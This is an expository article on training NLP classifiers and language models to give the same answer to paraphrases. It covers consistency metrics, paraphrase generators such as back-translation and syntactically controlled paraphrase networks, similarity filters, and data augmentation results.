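# Training language-processing models to give the same answer to paraphrases: data augmentation, adversarial training and consistency losses

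## What paraphrase invariance means and how it is measured

A model is paraphrase invariant if it gives the same output for every rewording of a text that keeps its meaning. For example, a paraphrase-invariant film-review classifier always gives "a dull film" and "a boring movie" the same verdict. Researchers in natural language processing have tried to train models to have this property since the late 2010s, because models that score well on a standard test often change their answers when the questions are reworded. Data augmentation adds reworded copies of training examples to the training set, while adversarial training adds rewordings that the current model gets wrong. A consistency loss penalises a model for making different predictions on a text and its rewording.

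A text classifier assigns each text x one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative", by computing a probability p(y | x) for each label y. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to minimize the average loss over a set of texts that people have already labelled. The usual loss on one example is −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. It is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Because the average covers only the wordings in the training set, a model can bring it close to zero by relying on particular words that happen to go with a label, and the loss does not penalize it for treating a rewording differently. The same holds for question answerers and for semantic parsers, which turn a sentence into a formal command or database query.

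Most of the methods date from about 2017 to 2022. At the start of that period, a typical model was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. BERT and related models, such as RoBERTa, then replaced recurrent networks as the typical choice. Developers pretrain such a model on a large quantity of unlabelled text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. These newer models were still sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites Gan and Ng (2019), who found that accuracy fell substantially on paraphrased reading-comprehension questions, and Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that pretrained language models often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual queries.

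In symbols, let f(x) be the model's output on a text x. The model is paraphrase-invariant if

f(x) = f(x′)

for every text x and every meaning-preserving rewrite x′ of it. The equation does not mention the correct answer, so a model can satisfy it and still be wrong.

The definition also leaves open which rewrites count. Researchers mostly want label-preserving rewrites, meaning that the original's correct answer is still correct, and sameness of meaning is usually a good guide to that, though not a perfect one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A rewrite can also change the meaning without changing the label. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural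 language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewrite of "The man got a discount" because, in the problem at hand, both sentences support the conclusion that the man is smiling.

People are not perfectly invariant either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on a set of questions about values, people give the same answer to paraphrases about 85% of the time, while eight of nine language models do so 100% of the time. That is too consistent for a model meant to simulate survey respondents. The case for strict invariance is much stronger when a question has one correct answer, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right.

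### Average case and worst case

Nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence. Researchers therefore test on rewrites from a generator, which is any procedure that produces them, such as a translation system or a language model. Given a generator G, and writing 1[·] for a function that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the average-case error is

E over (x, y) and x′ ~ G(x) of 1[f(x′) ≠ y].

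This is the chance of a wrong answer when G picks the wording. The worst-case error uses a set S(x) of rewrites for each text:

E over (x, y) of the maximum, over x′ in S(x), of 1[f(x′) ≠ y].

Worst-case error counts a question as failed if the model gets even one paraphrase of it wrong. This measure matters most when somebody is looking for wording that makes the model fail. A procedure that searches for such wording automatically is called an attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises an early attack from 2018, in which Ribeiro and colleagues took inputs that a model classified correctly and generated paraphrases of each until the prediction changed or the paraphrase drifted too far from the original meaning.

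In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A researcher rewrites each question once, and 8 of the 80 correct answers become wrong. The flip rate, which is the share of correctly answered inputs whose answer becomes wrong after rewording, is 8/80, or 10%. The researcher then rewrites each question five times, and the model gets 24 of the 80 wrong in at least one rewrite. The worst-of-five flip rate is 24/80, or 30%, three times the rate for a single rewrite, and the model answers only 56 of the 100 questions correctly in every wording.

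The model is the same in both tests, but the number of chances to fail is different. If every rewrite had an independent 10% chance of flipping an answer, five rewrites would flip about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) of the correct answers at least once. If the same eight questions failed every time, the figure would stay at 10%. A result of 30% means that some questions are more likely to flip than others, but that the failures are not limited to the same few questions. A worst-case figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of rewrites and what generated them.

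### Accuracy and consistency

If the single rewrite in the example also turns 8 of the 20 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy is 80% on both wordings. Comparing the two scores therefore misses the 16 answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Faghih and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in real models. They tested 13 language models on paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini wrote and two automatic checks accepted as equivalent. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its score was the same when they used its most frequent result across all wordings of each question. Yet 33.8% of its correct answers had become wrong and 6.9% of its other answers had become correct, about 22 questions in each direction.

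Taking the most frequent result also hides occasional failures. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems correctly in their original wording, and 89.7% on average over the wordings. Faghih and colleagues report a flip rate of only 1.9% when each problem is judged by majority vote over its wordings. But the same answers give a flip rate of 25.9% when it is measured as the share of problems solved as originally worded that the model failed in at least one other wording. The model solved only 70.0% of the sample in every wording. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses "flip rate" differently, to mean how often a particular rewriting rule makes a model fail.

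Srikanth and colleagues proposed a measure that treats both directions alike. They collect several paraphrases of each problem into a "bucket". Their paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases from the same bucket. If θ is the share of a bucket's paraphrases that the model gets right, two random draws are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over buckets gives

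P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)].

The variance of correctness within a bucket is θ(1 − θ), which links P_C to a standard decomposition of variance. For a model with overall accuracy A, the total variance of correctness is A(1 − A). This is the sum of the average variance within buckets, which comes from wording, and the variance of θ between buckets, which comes from some problems being harder than others. Dividing the within-bucket part by the total gives the proportion of variance due to paraphrasing.

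Accuracy alone cannot separate these two sources. Three imaginary models, each with five paraphrases per problem and 80% accuracy, could look like this:

| Pattern of answers | Right on every wording | P_C | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five right on 80% of problems, all five wrong on the rest | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| All five right on half the problems, three of five on the other half | 50% | 0.76 | 75% |
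| Four of five right on every problem | 0% | 0.68 | 100% |

The model in the top row lacks some knowledge or skill, so rewording its questions would not help. The model in the bottom row can solve every problem but fails one time in five because of the phrasing. P_C needs to be read alongside accuracy because a classifier that gives every text the same label is perfectly consistent. Outside two-way classification, P_C also counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

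To estimate P_C, Srikanth and colleagues had crowdworkers paraphrase 1,000 everyday reasoning problems and kept 7,782 paraphrases after checking them by hand. On one of their four datasets, a recurrent network reached 60.4% accuracy with a P_C of 0.74, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model reached 84.6% with a P_C of 0.90. By the formulas above, wording accounts for a little over half of the variance in the recurrent network's correctness and a little under two-fifths of the variance in RoBERTa's. Pretraining explains at least some of the improvement. Srikanth and colleagues also compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and found that consistency rose with each increase in pretraining text, fastest up to 100 million tokens.

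### Failures in recent models

Larger models and more pretraining have not removed the problem. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that a model already answered correctly and had another model paraphrase them. They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, accepted the paraphrase as equivalent. They also switched off random sampling in the answering model, so that a changed answer had to come from the changed wording.

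Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, answered 246 of 790 TruthfulQA questions correctly. When an ordinary copy of the same model paraphrased those questions, Qwen2.5-3B failed on 81 of the 246 (33%) with one paraphrase each, and on 183 (74%) for at least one of five paraphrases. With the same paraphraser, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 84 of 247 questions with one paraphrase and on 182 for at least one of five.

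Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce highly rewarded outputs, to train the paraphraser to cause failures. A paraphrase received no reward if it changed the meaning, and a higher reward if it differed from the other candidates and led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer. With the trained paraphraser, Qwen2.5-3B's failures rose to 118 (48%) after one paraphrase and 214 (87%) after five.

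The increase overstates how much harder each paraphrase became. The judge accepted 65% of the untrained paraphraser's output and 87% of the trained one's, and rejected paraphrases never count as failures. If those acceptance rates also hold for the questions each model had answered correctly, the failure rate per valid paraphrase rose only from about 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from about 53% to 63% for Llama. The judge may also have been slightly lenient. Human annotators accepted 83% of single paraphrases in a sample of 100 questions, so a few of the failures probably come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. The instructions to the paraphraser also suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few users would choose.

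Stronger models do better on the same test. GPT-5 failed on 6.2% of its TruthfulQA questions after one paraphrase from the trained generator and on 14.6% after five. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, it failed on 9.9% and 26.0%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also found a drop in newer models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on close variants. Those variants are related questions rather than strict paraphrases, so it is unknown how much of the drop is due to wording.

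*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, tested four models on 262 prompts and on rewrites of them by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and detected no statistically reliable shift in behaviour. It concludes only that the models were robust to these rewrites, which does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

### Same-generator and held-out-generator tests

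That restriction matters more once a model has trained on paraphrases. A same-generator test uses paraphrases from the generator that produced the training paraphrases, while a held-out-generator test uses a generator that wasn't used in training. If the training generator mostly swaps synonyms, a model may learn to ignore synonym swaps but still fail when clauses are reordered. A same-generator test would show a large improvement without detecting that failure.

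The choice of generator affects scores even without such training. Srikanth and colleagues found RoBERTa more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of their four datasets. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure.

Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on their trained generator's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, each paired with the correct answer. They then measured the share of test questions that it answered correctly in every valid wording. This share rose from 6.1% to 16.9% when the same generator wrote the test paraphrases. It rose from 5.7% to 18.3% when DeepSeek-V3, which was not used in training, wrote them, so the gain carried over to a new generator. On PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the share rose from 3.8% to 8.1% with the training generator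 and from 6.1% to 10.6% with DeepSeek-V3.

This is encouraging, but the held-out generators were all language models and may share patterns of phrasing that human writers lack. Yu and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, not with one fine-tuned on the original wordings, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering such questions. The experiments of 2017 to 2022 used weaker generators and smaller models, and they raise the same question of whether training on paraphrases teaches a model to give the same answer whenever the meaning is the same, or only when the rewording comes from a particular generator.

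## How training paraphrases were generated and checked

Training a model on paraphrases takes thousands and sometimes millions of them, so researchers usually generated them with software. A good generator changes the wording enough to teach the model something while keeping the correct answer the same. These aims conflict because each extra change could alter the meaning.

Synonym substitution replaces individual words, back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, and a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) rewrites a sentence with a different grammatical structure. The table shows how each might rewrite a sentence from a film review. The SCPN rewrite comes from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018), and the other two are invented.

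| Generator | Sentence |
|---|---|
| (original) | there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer |
| Synonym substitution | there is no delight in watching a child suffer |
| Back-translation | there is no joy in seeing a child suffer |
| SCPN | in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure |

### Synonym substitution

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes a procedure that most synonym attacks share. The program lists candidate replacements for each word, ranks the words by their influence on the model's prediction, and replaces them one at a time. After each replacement it runs the new sentence through automatic filters, and it stops when the model's answer changes. A program that only generates extra training data can use the same lists and filters without querying the model.

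Candidate replacements often come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. "Recommend" has one sense close to "commend" and another close to "urge". Only "commend" fits the review "I highly recommend it", but a program that pools the synonyms of every sense may write "I highly urge it". PWWS, an attack, pools synonyms in this way, and Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements it made in news articles. Using an automatic tool to identify word senses, they found that about 20% matched the original word's sense and 75% belonged to a different sense. Most of the rest changed only the form of the word, such as its tense.

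Other programs choose words with similar vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how each word is used, or use BERT to predict which words would fit in the same place. Chiang and Lee found even fewer true synonyms among these candidates. On average, a list of 30 contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense when it came from word vectors, and 0.08 when BERT filled a blank. BERT's suggestions fit the context but can change the meaning, since "terrible" and "wonderful" both fit the blank in "a ___ film". These counts are probably too low because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement.

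However, people also rejected most replacements. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers 100 replacements in context from each of four attacks. For 24% of the replacements by TextFooler, an attack based on word vectors, the workers' average rating was at least "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived. This fell to 13% for PWWS, and to 7% and 3% for two attacks based on BERT. Errors accumulate over a sentence. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being acceptable, two replacements in the same sentence are both acceptable only about 6% of the time. With a similar calculation, Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful rewrites preserved the meaning throughout.

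*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* includes an example in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is hardly a mistake because the new phrase is negative.

These figures probably overstate the problems with using synonym substitution to generate ordinary training data. All the replacements came from successful attacks, which search for changed predictions and so tend to find changed meanings. Some replacements that changed the meaning may also have left the label unchanged. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym substitution. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original examples and 71% of the examples that an attack had constructed to expose a weakness in the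 model.

### Back-translation

To back-translate an English sentence, a program translates it into another language, such as French, and then back into English. Translation models learn from whole sentences, so they can change several words together and usually keep the grammar intact.

A translation model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Greedy search always takes the most probable item. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial translations, extends each one, and returns the most probable complete translation it found.

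Beam search works well for translation but tends to produce near-copies when used to paraphrase by back-translation. If the French translation is accurate, the original English wording, or something close to it, is usually among the most probable translations back into English. Beam search therefore tends to restore common phrases and replace unusual ones with common ones. In one of Iyyer and colleagues' examples, "something else far more pleasurable" became "something else much more enjoyable", and the rest of the sentence hardly changed.

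*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) measured how beam search affects variety, although its purpose was to make training data for translation systems. Beam-search output was very easy to predict. When a system was trained on it, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the system was choosing between, fell below 2 after only five passes through the data. Randomly sampled data was harder to predict and more useful. Adding 24 million sentence pairs raised the average BLEU score, which measures agreement with human translations, from 31.0 to 31.8 with beam search and to 33.5 with sampling. Sampling did not have this advantage for systems with little human-translated data.

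Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different sentences. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how often the less probable words appear. If the model gives word w a probability p(w), sampling at temperature T uses

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ_v p(v)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. Suppose that three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling at T = 1 uses those probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.7 they become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and as T approaches 0 the first word's probability approaches 1, which is the same as greedy search.

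Lowering the temperature affects very improbable words much more than likelier ones. For example, if one suitable word has a 95% chance at each step and 10,000 unsuitable words share the other 5% equally, a 20-word sentence generated at T = 1 has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsuitable word. At T = 0.7, the chance of an unsuitable word falls to about 0.03% per step and about 0.6% per sentence.

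Sampled translations can add details that aren't in the source. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* includes one that begins with "Mr President", although the German original doesn't mention a president. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) attributes unnatural samples partly to label smoothing, a common training method that makes a model give every word a little probability. It found that translations stayed accurate and still varied when the sampler could not choose low-probability words.

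Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, instead adjusted the sampling temperature when back-translating texts through French to train classifiers. A temperature of 0 gave valid but identical paraphrases, and a temperature of 1 gave varied but barely readable ones. Their classifiers did best with temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9.

Another way to get more variety is to start from sentences that people have already translated. Wieting, Mallinson and Gimpel (2017), in *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext*, used English sentences with human translations in Czech, French or German. They translated the human translations back into English with a model and paired each result with the original English sentence. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, applied this method to a Czech–English collection of mostly film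 subtitles and produced more than 50 million pairs. Although they used beam search, the two sentences in many pairs differ considerably, probably because subtitle translations are loose. For example, "so, what's half an hour?" is paired with "half an hour won't kill you."

Wieting and colleagues found that the machine-written sentences in such pairs repeated words more often than the human-written ones and used fewer rare words. For example, the translation model wrote "put at risk" where a person had written "endangering". A classifier could tell the human sentences from the machine translations with 72% to 93% accuracy, depending on the collection. A model trained on back-translations may therefore get little practice with rare words or with the less predictable phrasing of human writers.

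### Syntactically controlled paraphrase networks

Iyyer and colleagues designed SCPN to vary sentence structure. They used ParaNMT-50M as training data and ran a parser on both sentences of each pair. A parser is a program that divides a sentence into nested grammatical units and returns them as a tree, called a parse. For "She drove home.", the tree starts with the whole sentence, which splits into a noun phrase ("She"), a verb phrase ("drove home") and a full stop. The verb phrase then splits further.

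The network learned to generate the second sentence of each pair from the first sentence and the parse of the second. Iyyer and colleagues also trained it on each pair in reverse, to offset the translation model's biases. The 50 million pairs didn't need to be labeled by hand, because the parser identified how the structure changed in each one.

Few users would want to write a full parse for every paraphrase, so Iyyer and colleagues let them specify a template, the top two levels of the parse tree. The template for the SCPN rewrite in the opening table is a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. But when the network received only a template, it often lost the meaning and produced short, formulaic sentences. It seemed to depend on the full parse to determine the output's length and clause order.

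They solved this by generating each paraphrase in two stages. First, a separate network uses the input sentence's parse and the chosen template to produce a complete parse for the new sentence. SCPN then writes the paraphrase from the input sentence and the completed parse. The parses from the first stage matched the template 99.9% of the time, but the finished sentences matched it only 51.6% of the time. When SCPN received the parse of a real paraphrase instead, 64.5% of its sentences matched.

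A template can also be unsuitable for a sentence. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", SCPN produced "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief" with one template, but with a question template it produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?", which changes the meaning. Iyyer and colleagues used the 20 most common templates in ParaNMT-50M for every input, so they needed a way to discard such failures.

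They applied two automatic filters. The first required an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5 between the original and the paraphrase (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words). The second required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a model that Wieting and Gimpel had trained to compare meanings. They chose both thresholds after looking at examples. The overlap filter removes nonsense but also good paraphrases that use mostly new words, so the surviving paraphrases are mainly rearrangements.

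### Variety and validity

Back-translation, by contrast, mostly replaced words and kept the sentence structure. Iyyer and colleagues compared SCPN with a system that translated English into Czech and back using beam search. That system changed "frailty" to "weakness" and "ruthlessness" to "recklessness" in an otherwise almost unchanged review. Its output had the same template as the input in 28.7% of cases. Some of the other outputs were still similar in structure to their inputs, because one extra phrase near the top of the parse tree is enough to prevent a match.

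SCPN's variety came from the parse it received as well as from its training data. Iyyer and colleagues trained another version on the same pairs without giving it a parse, and 38.6% of its paraphrases had the same template as the input, a higher share than with back-translation.

The extra variety did not make SCPN's paraphrases noticeably less accurate. Crowdworkers rated 100 paraphrases from each system, all with a different template from the original. They also labelled 100 adversarial examples from each system on two tasks, SST and SICK. SST involves classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, and SICK involves deciding how two short sentences are logically related, for example whether one follows from the other.

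| Human judgement | SCPN | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical paraphrase | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| Ungrammatical paraphrase | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Not a paraphrase | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| Adversarial example kept its label, SST | 77.1% | 68.1% |
| Adversarial example kept its label, SICK | 77.7% | 81.0% |

With samples this small, the difference on SICK could easily be due to chance, and even the nine-point difference on SST is weak evidence that SCPN preserves labels better. Some of SCPN's failed paraphrases dropped the words that mattered most. One rewrite of a film review left out the opening words "moody, heartbreaking".

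The adversarial figures don't show how many training rewrites would have the wrong label. An adversarial example is a rewrite that changed the model's answer, and a rewrite that changes the correct label is especially likely to do so. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 paraphrases, of which 50 change the correct label and 950 are valid. If the model's answer changes on 45 of the 50 and on 150 of the 950, then 150 of the 195 adversarial examples, or 77%, kept their label, compared with 95% of all the paraphrases.

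Iyyer and colleagues tried to make back-translation more varied by using diverse beam search, which favours candidates that differ from one another. Crowdworkers judged that 49% of its outputs were not paraphrases at all.

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, controlled the vocabulary instead of the structure. Their paraphraser learns to rewrite a question using a suggested word or phrase, so different suggestions lead to different rewrites of the same question. They trained it on about 630,000 examples from two collections of similar questions, and took suggestions for new questions from a database of paraphrased words and phrases.

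Raters judged 78.1% of a sample of 3,000 rewrites to be equivalent to the original and 78.6% to be fluent. The changes were often small. One rewrite of a question about measures changed "incompatible with what?" to "inconsistent with what?" Another rewrite of the same question changed "cannot uphold" to "has not been able to uphold", which turns a statement about a court's powers into one about its record. This is an error if rewrites must preserve meaning, but it may be acceptable if they only need to preserve the expected answer, which may still be the same.

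For topic classification, Xie and colleagues kept the words most informative about the topic and randomly replaced some of the others, because back-translation gave them little control over which words survived. The results are not paraphrases, but they are likely to keep the right topic label.

### Similarity filters

Checking every rewrite by hand would remove most of the benefit of generating them automatically. Researchers therefore filtered rewrites with a similarity score. A model turns the original and the rewrite into vectors u and v, and the program calculates their cosine similarity,

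cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The program discards any rewrite with a score below a chosen threshold.

Wieting and Gimpel tested such a score on ParaNMT-50M. They divided the pairs into five bands by score, and two experts rated 100 pairs from each band. Weighting those ratings by the number of pairs in each band gives a rough estimate of the effect of different score thresholds. A "strong" paraphrase here has the same meaning, apart from unimportant details.

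| Minimum score | Pairs kept | Strong paraphrases among them | Share of all strong paraphrases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 million | 56% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 39 million | 66% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 32 million | 73% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 18 million | 86% | 58% |

A threshold of 0.8 removes most of the bad pairs, but it also removes about 11 million good ones. The pairs it removes tend to be the most heavily reworded. On average, pairs with scores above 0.8 shared 35% of their three-word sequences, compared with 17% for scores of 0.6 to 0.8 and 7% for scores of 0.4 to 0.6. This is partly because the score represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors, so putting the same words in a new order still gets a perfect score, while a faithful paraphrase with different words gets a lower one.

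Heavily reworded examples are also the ones a model is most likely to get wrong, and so to learn from. With the usual loss, −log p, each example raises the model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. An unusual rewrite that confuses the model (p = 0.1) therefore raises the score nine times as much as a near-copy it handles well (p = 0.9). If the rewrite has changed the correct answer, however, training raises the score of what is now the wrong label just as strongly, and the model learns to ignore a difference that matters.

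Experiments by Wieting and colleagues give this argument only modest support. They trained models to judge how similar two sentences are, and tried leaving out training pairs that shared too many or too few words. The best results usually came from excluding pairs with more than 60% or 70% overlap. On human-written pairs from Wikipedia, many of them near-duplicates, this filtering raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.658 to 0.674 for a model that averages word vectors. On back-translated pairs, the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.661 for the averaging model but fell from 0.669 to 0.666 for a recurrent model.

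Filters also miss small edits that reverse the meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news articles with synonyms and with antonyms, and found that a widely used sentence model gave both kinds of rewrite about the same similarity score. Even with random common words as replacements, the average score stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, while the thresholds used in attacks are often about 0.85 or lower. Such a model gives a high score to two sentences that differ in one word out of twenty, regardless of which word differs.

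Raising the threshold far enough improves the rewrites but leaves few of them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used human ratings to set minimum scores of 0.90 for each replaced word and 0.98 for the sentence, and added a grammar check to TextFooler. The average rating for preserving meaning in film-review sentences rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5. The stricter attack produced only 825 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, compared with 7,382 before. Hauser and colleagues objected that these thresholds discard replacements people accept, since their own raters had approved some with lower scores.

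Gan and Ng used different similarity thresholds for test and training questions. For test questions, they required a similarity of at least 0.95 and kept a rewrite only if two human raters agreed it was equivalent. For training questions, they lowered the threshold to 0.9 to get more varied wording, and to 0.83 when the suggested words came from the passage that contained the answer. They expected the training questions to be noisier and did not have anyone check them. The 78.1% equivalence rate comes from rewrites that had passed the 0.95 threshold, so the rate among training questions was probably lower.

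## Adding labelled paraphrases to the training set

The simplest way to train on generated paraphrases is to give each one the original text's label and add it to the training set. The model and the training procedure stay the same. In most experiments, this made models more robust to the kind of rewording added and hardly changed their accuracy on ordinary inputs. But most of the tests used the same kind of rewording as the training data.

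### The augmented loss

Suppose that the training set contains texts x₁, x₂ and so on, that text xᵢ has the label yᵢ, and that a generator writes several rewrites x′ᵢⱼ of it. Training then minimizes

L = −Σᵢ [ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | x′ᵢⱼ) ],

where i runs over the originals and j over the rewrites of each one. For example, a classifier might give the correct label, "negative", a probability of 0.95 for "a dull film" but only 0.3 for "a boring movie". The original adds 0.05 to the loss and the rewrite adds 1.20, so training mainly corrects the rewrite. The formula never compares the two predictions with each other. It brings them together only by pushing both towards the same label.

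Copying the label assumes that the paraphrase has the same correct label as the original. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) explains the same assumption for images, saying that a rotated photograph must be as likely to show a bird as the original. Paraphrase generators change the correct answer fairly often, whereas rotation rarely changes what a photograph shows.

Random labelling mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. If there are two labels and a random fifth of the rewrites have the wrong one, the loss on the rewrites is lowest when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.8. The model becomes less confident but still chooses correctly. But if a generator regularly drops the word "not", it turns "the jokes are not funny" into "the jokes are funny" and keeps the label "negative", so the model learns to label a plainly positive sentence as negative.

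Rewrites also change the mix of text the model learns from. With ten rewrites per original, more than nine-tenths of the training set is machine-written. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) warns that if the alterations are poorly chosen, the average loss can be a poor estimate of the loss on real data, and the harm can exceed the benefit. It also points out that altered copies are not independent examples. A thousand reviews with nine rewrites each contain much less information than ten thousand different reviews.

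### Retraining on new sentence structures

Iyyer and colleagues tested augmentation with SCPN, their network for changing sentence structure. They trained recurrent networks on SST, the film-review task, and SICK, the task of judging how two sentences are related. They rewrote held-out examples using ten templates. An example counted as flipped if the model answered the original correctly but got at least one rewrite wrong. For comparison, they ran the same test with the ten most probable back-translations of each sentence.

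Next, Iyyer and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with the same templates, added the rewrites to the training set and retrained the models. They did the same with back-translation. Each row of the table shows a model's results on rewrites from the generator named in that row.

| Generator and task | Flipped before | Flipped after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
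| SCPN, SST | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Back-translation, SST | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| SCPN, SICK | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Back-translation, SICK | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's rewrites removed about a quarter of the flips on SST and two-fifths of those on SICK. Back-translation's rewrites were easier for the models even before this training, so its lower final flip rates don't mean that it produced more robust models.

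Iyyer and colleagues suggest that back-translation failed to help on SST because it varied the sentence structure too little. That can't be the whole explanation, since back-translation nearly halved the flips on SICK. SICK consists almost entirely of short, simple sentences, so the same word substitutions may have appeared in both the training and test rewrites. SST's more complicated sentences may have produced fewer repeated patterns for the model to learn.

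Some of the improvement with SCPN may also not be real. Crowdworkers found that about 23% of its adversarial examples no longer had the original label. If a model keeps its old answer on such an example, it is counted as robust even though the answer is now wrong. Training on similar paraphrases with copied labels encourages models to keep the old answer.

Iyyer and colleagues caution that the experiment shows robustness only to the templates SCPN used. They expected a larger set of templates to help against less restricted rewording, but did not test this. Two later papers, *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (2021) and *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (2022), trained classifiers on paraphrases from new systems and attacked the classifiers with SCPN. Both report fewer successful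 attacks and slightly lower ordinary accuracy, but the new systems, like SCPN, specialized in changing sentence structure.

### Replacement rules approved by people

A developer may want to fix a model's failure on a particular wording without generating every possible paraphrase. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for search-and-replace rules, such as "movie" → "film", that change a model's answers on many texts. They called these rules SEARs.

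Their program starts by back-translating correctly classified texts through Portuguese and French, and keeps the paraphrases that change the model's answer. To judge whether a paraphrase x′ preserves the meaning of x, the program calculates

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)),

where P is the probability that the translation models assign to an output. The division is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the probability among them, so each one looks improbable on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowdworkers' judgements to set the minimum score at 0.0008, which means that an acceptable paraphrase can be up to 1,250 times less probable than an exact copy.

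The program then turns each successful paraphrase into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", one candidate is "What" → "Which". Others add the next word ("What color" → "Which color") or its part of speech ("What" + noun → "Which" + noun). The shortest rule is too broad, because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" The program keeps a rule only if at least 90% of its rewrites pass the meaning test.

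From the remaining rules, the program selects a set R that makes

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · 1[f(r(x)) ≠ f(x)]

as large as possible, counting only rewrites that pass the meaning test. Each text contributes only the score of its best rule, so a rule that flips the same texts as an earlier one adds little. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the program repeatedly adds whichever rule raises the total most. This shortcut always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

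Finally, 26 students, graduates and professors with training in machine learning or language processing reviewed 20 rules for each of two tasks: sentiment classification of film reviews, and visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. On average, they accepted 17.3 of the sentiment rules but only 8.7 of the visual-question rules. The rejected rules included "are" → "is", which produces questions like "Where is the water bottles?" The accepted rules flipped 14.2% of correct answers to visual questions and 10.9% of correct sentiment predictions. Rules that the reviewers wrote themselves flipped only about 3% on each task.

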